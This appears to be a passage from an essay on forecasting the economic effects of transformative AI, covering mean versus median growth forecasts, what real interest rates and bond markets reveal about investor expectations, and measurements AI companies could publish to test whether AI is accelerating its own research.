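If an economy grows by 3 percent a year for 25 years, its output becomes about 2.1 times as large. If it grows by 3 percent for 15 years and then by 30 percent for ten, output becomes about 21 times as large. Suppose the faster path has a 20 percent chance. Mean output is then

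$$0.8 \times 2.1 + 0.2 \times 21 \approx 6$$

times today's level, while the median stays near 2.1.

Neither figure is a good summary. The median doesn't reflect the possibility of very fast growth. The mean corresponds to steady growth of about 7.4 percent a year, which doesn't happen on either path. A government that planned for 7.4 percent would probably borrow far too much, and would still be unprepared for 30 percent.

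The median can also jump when opinions barely change. If the chance of the faster path rises from 49 to 51 percent, the median jumps from about 2.1 to 21. If that chance rises from 5 to 45 percent, a much more important change, the median stays the same. A steady median forecast therefore doesn't show that forecasters have ignored the news about AI.

A better report would give the chance that research AI arrives by a certain date, the chance that growth changes if it does, and a range for growth in each case. The range matters because a median alone doesn't show whether there is a large minority chance of explosive growth. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the economists' median forecast under very fast AI progress was 3.5 percent growth. Their 80 percent range for 2050 went up only to 7 percent, so they gave roughly a one in ten chance to anything faster.

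### What interest rates show

Investors have money at stake, so the prices they pay may reveal what they expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose using real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, to gauge these expectations. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so real rates rise if enough people expect this. Rates also rise if enough people expect AI to kill everyone, because savings would then be useless.

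Chow and colleagues also found that when real interest rates were higher in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, economic growth tended to be higher over the following decades. Share prices are harder to interpret because faster growth could raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would make those future profits worth less today, and the prospect of extinction would lower share prices.

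Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year or causes human extinction. In an earlier version of the argument, they noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low and concluded that either such AI was probably a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it.

Halperin repeated the argument in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, March 2026). The 30-year real rate was then 2.75 percent, the highest in more than twenty years but far below what he would expect if investors anticipated 30 percent growth. He also said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5 percent growth instead of 2 or 3.

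The two growth paths from the previous example show how much such rates could reveal. In a simple version of the theory, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If people are otherwise patient, the 25-year real interest rate $r$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{(1+r)^{25}} = \text{the average of } \frac{1}{G}$$

where $G$ is the factor by which incomes grow. This gives the following rates:

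| Chance of the faster path | 25-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 20 percent | 3.8 percent |
| 50 percent | 5.5 percent |
| 100 percent | 13.1 percent |

A 20 percent chance of the jump raises the rate by only 0.8 percentage points, because savings are most valuable in the future where the jump doesn't happen. Even a 20 percent chance of infinite wealth, or of extinction, would raise it by only about 0.9 points. Present rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth within 25 years, but weak evidence that they think it very unlikely, since many other things could change rates by less than a point.

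Real rates have risen during 2026. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that real rates account for most of the increase in ten-year American rates between late February and late September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports a ten-year real rate of 2.92 percent in mid-November. Analysts disagree about the cause. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term rates to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026).

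AI companies are also borrowing heavily, which could raise rates even if nobody expects an explosion. By mid-August, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds, more than twice the total for 2025 (金融界, *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率，全球经济与股市繁荣面临“资本稀缺”考验*, 2026). Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead. If AI had been holding up long-term rates, they should have fallen when investors sold AI shares in early November, but they barely moved. This test is sensible but covers only one week.

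Some economists doubt that better AI has to raise interest rates. In Caleb Maresca's model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. This can happen if the gains go mainly to shareholders, while others expect to become poorer and save more in safe bonds. But in Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the expectation of such AI raised rates substantially, so the result evidently depends on who people expect to benefit.

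*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied American government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and stayed lower for weeks. Rates fell most around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. In the simple theory, this would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. But investors might also have thought that AI would improve government finances and make the bonds safer.

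The direction of the effect may also depend on which models one counts. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that rates rose by about 0.1 points around the typical release of a model that anyone could download. With those releases included, the overall effect was hard to distinguish from zero. A very large rise in real rates would still be important evidence, but forecasters can't infer much about AI from small movements in either direction.

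### Why a good record may not help

People with excellent records on questions about the next few months may be no better than others at predicting a change of growth regime. Someone who always predicts that the current trend will continue will be right nearly every time until it breaks.

Suppose one forecaster gives a break a 1 percent chance each year and another gives it 5 percent. A year without a break favours the first forecaster by only 0.99 to 0.95. Ten such years favour the first by about 1.5 to 1, which is still very weak evidence. Karnofsky's forecast was similarly hard to test, because it covered decades and he had no record of similar forecasts to check.

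Short-term questions are more useful for forecasting when research AI will arrive than for forecasting how it will affect the economy. If someone repeatedly predicts that AI will reach research milestones later than it does, we should expect their date for research AI to be too late as well. But we can't tell from this record whether they understand how an economy would respond to millions of artificial researchers. To test that, we would have to ask them about causes, such as how much a company's progress speeds up when only its AI labour increases.

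### Measurements that would separate the views early

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could publish without revealing their methods. They most want to know how fast software efficiency is improving inside the companies, how each company divides its research spending, and how much AI contributes to new discoveries.

Spending matters because faster progress could simply be the result of more research effort. To measure the growth of that effort, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. Suppose that in one year a company doubles its staff, triples its compute for experiments and uses a hundred times as much AI labour. If 30 percent of its spending goes on staff, 60 percent on experiments and 10 percent on AI labour, its research effort grows by a factor of

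$$2^{0.3} \times 3^{0.6} \times 100^{0.1} \approx 3.8$$

If the shares are instead 20, 50 and 30 percent, effort grows almost eightfold. If software efficiency quadruples in the same year, the returns to research effort would be about 1.04 with the first set of shares and 0.67 with the second. Outsiders who didn't know the shares therefore couldn't tell whether the company was above the threshold of 1.

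Researchers also need to test improvements on models of several sizes. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that, for the main stage of training, efficiency has risen 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold for the largest. If many improvements help only in very large training runs, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon run out of discoveries they could use. But developers may have found methods that suit large models because they kept buying more chips, and they might look for others if the supply stopped growing.

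The following measurements would help to distinguish the main views before a change appeared in national growth figures:

| Measurement | If AI research is speeding itself up | If something else sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency, compared with growth of research inputs | Efficiency grows faster each year without faster growth in staff or chips | Efficiency speeds up only when spending does |
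| The same improvements, tested on small and large models | Many of them work at every size | Most of them need ever larger training runs |
| Progress of similar teams, some with the newest model and some with the previous one | The newest model brings a larger gain than the one before it | Each new model helps less, because teams are waiting for experiments |
| Number of important discoveries made by AI, and the human time needed to check them | Discoveries rise while checking time falls | People spend most of the time they save on checking |
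| AI use and total output at the same firms outside AI | Little change at first if the speed-up is narrow, then rising output as it spreads | Individual tasks get faster, but output hardly changes |

Companies could begin comparing teams with their next model and have results within months. The link between AI use and output at ordinary firms would take longer to measure, but it matters most for the disagreement with economists.
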